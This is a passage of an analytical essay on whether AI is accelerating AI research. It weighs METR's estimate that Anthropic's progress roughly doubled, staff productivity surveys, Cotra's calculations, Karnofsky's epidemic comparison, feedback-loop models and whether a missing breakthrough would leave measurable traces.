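Until November, nearly all the evidence on this question came from AI companies. METR's assessment of 5 November was the first substantial outside check. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, though different choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too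 low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but Rodriguez reports that these could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's report is redacted, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" (statement quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

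Progress comes from better software and more computing, so if computing doesn't grow faster, researchers must more than double their pace to double the pace of progress. If software and computing used to contribute one unit a year each, software must now contribute three for the total to double from two to four. If software used to contribute twice as much as computing, it must improve 2.5 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for other causes of the acceleration.

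Software progress depends on both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work done, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster, and Cotra's rough final estimate is ten times as much work.

*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The agreement with Cotra's figure is encouraging, but her estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, and the staff's answers came from informal polls and interviews. METR (2026) reviewed a similar survey earlier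 in the year and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its framing and people's poor record of judging their own speed-up.

Some forecasters had predicted a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR is right, the result counts against the view behind that forecast. It is also the kind of evidence that critics had asked believers for, because a speed-up of 1.1 times would have counted against the believers.

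The doubled pace, the 26% and the twelvefold productivity all describe one company in the same few months, and mostly the same models. Together, then, they are one fairly strong piece of evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, not three pieces of evidence that the transition is near. A comparable result from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, with different staff and tests, would add more than another measurement at Anthropic.

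### The comparison with an epidemic

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that people can foresee an unfamiliar event even if nothing like it seems to be on the way. His main example in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In January 2020, hospitals were not overflowing and schools were open, but the small number of infections was growing exponentially, and some people worked out what would follow. He also compares the problem to heating water. The water shows no visible change between 70°F and 150°F, but anyone who knows that water boils at 212°F can predict that it will boil.

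Suppose 1,000 people in a city are infected and the number doubles every four days. One in twenty will need a hospital bed, and 2,000 beds are free. On the first day, patients need only 50 beds. The beds run out when 40,000 people are infected, which takes 5.3 doublings, or about three weeks. If one in ten needs a bed, the beds run out only four days sooner. The forecast is therefore useful even while the hospitals are almost empty and nobody knows exactly how severe the disease is.

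A forecast that an epidemic will fill a city's hospitals works because people know how infection spreads, can count the cases and know roughly how many beds there are. It can still fail if people change their behaviour. If the city closes its schools, the hospitals may never fill, just as smaller families kept the world's population from following von Foerster's curve.

Karnofsky did not think people could forecast AI by extending a trend in how impressive it seems. Computers beat the best chess players long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats, and he had heard researchers call the same result both huge and minor. He therefore looked for quantities that change more regularly, such as the size and cost of models. He gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060.

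The comparison was fairly weak when he made it. People could measure the size of models but did not know how large a model had to be, and no AI was doing enough research for anyone to measure the feedback. By late 2026, AI was evidently helping to build better AI, so the mechanism was partly visible. The comparison is now closer, but it lacks something epidemiologists consider essential.

An outbreak grows by itself if each patient infects more than one other person on average. If each infects fewer than one, every chain of infection dies out, although cases can still rise if more and more infected travellers arrive. New chips and newly hired researchers can likewise speed up AI research from outside, so faster progress alone doesn't show that the feedback loop of AI improving AI can sustain itself.

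Cunningham and colleagues use a model in which the feedback loop sustains itself once the strength of the feedback, x, reaches 1. Below that threshold, feedback eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − x), so a strength of 0.5 doubles the pace, 0.75 quadruples it and 0.9 increases it tenfold. METR's estimate of a doubled pace is therefore consistent with a loop that is well short of sustaining itself, but also with the early stage of a loop that will sustain itself.

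Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. If the pace of progress doubled again without faster growth in staff or computing, that would favour Cotra's extrapolation over a one-time speedup. If the pace stayed at about twice the old rate through 2027, that would be good evidence against her extrapolation.

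The measurement is slow. After a year of data, METR could not rule out either 1.5 or 2.8 times the old pace, even before it varied its methods. If confirming a second doubling takes another year, and Cotra's fastest case is right, confirmation will come at about the same time as the transition. Hospitals had an advantage because cases doubled within days and health authorities counted them daily.

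### Whether a missing idea would leave a trace

All these indicators measure how well present methods work. If machines need a conceptual breakthrough before they can run AI research by themselves, the indicators could rise for years without showing that need. In Anthropic's index, for example, AI might come to lead 80% of the tasks while people still chose the research questions. The readings up to then could be the same whether the remaining 20% required a little more training or a new idea.

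A plateau would be more informative. If AI's share of the work stopped growing for two years while computing and spending continued to increase, and the unfinished tasks all required the same ability, it would be reasonable to suspect that researchers needed a new idea. The plateau would not indicate when they would find it. Naam's flat series might be an early sign of a plateau, or it might reflect how OpenAI selected its tasks.

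The indicators can also show that the search is speeding up. Suppose a missing idea has a hazard rate of 5% a year, which gives a 14% chance of finding it within three years. If AI makes researchers ten times as productive and the hazard rate rises in proportion, the chance rises to 78%. If much of the extra effort duplicates other work, so that the hazard rate rises only with the square root of effort, the chance rises to only 38%. A measured increase in research productivity is thus evidence for an earlier breakthrough even if nobody knows what the breakthrough is. It is much weaker evidence if AI is productive only at familiar kinds of work, because little of that work may bear on the missing idea.

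Once somebody has the idea, it should leave clearer traces, as the splitting of the uranium atom did. But physicists soon began keeping their results secret, and a modern laboratory would have similar reasons to hide a decisive advance. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions partly by arguing that explaining the speed-up could give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster. Outsiders might therefore see the effects of a breakthrough months before they learned its cause. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They might learn the cause sooner, but the public would benefit only if Anthropic let them report it.
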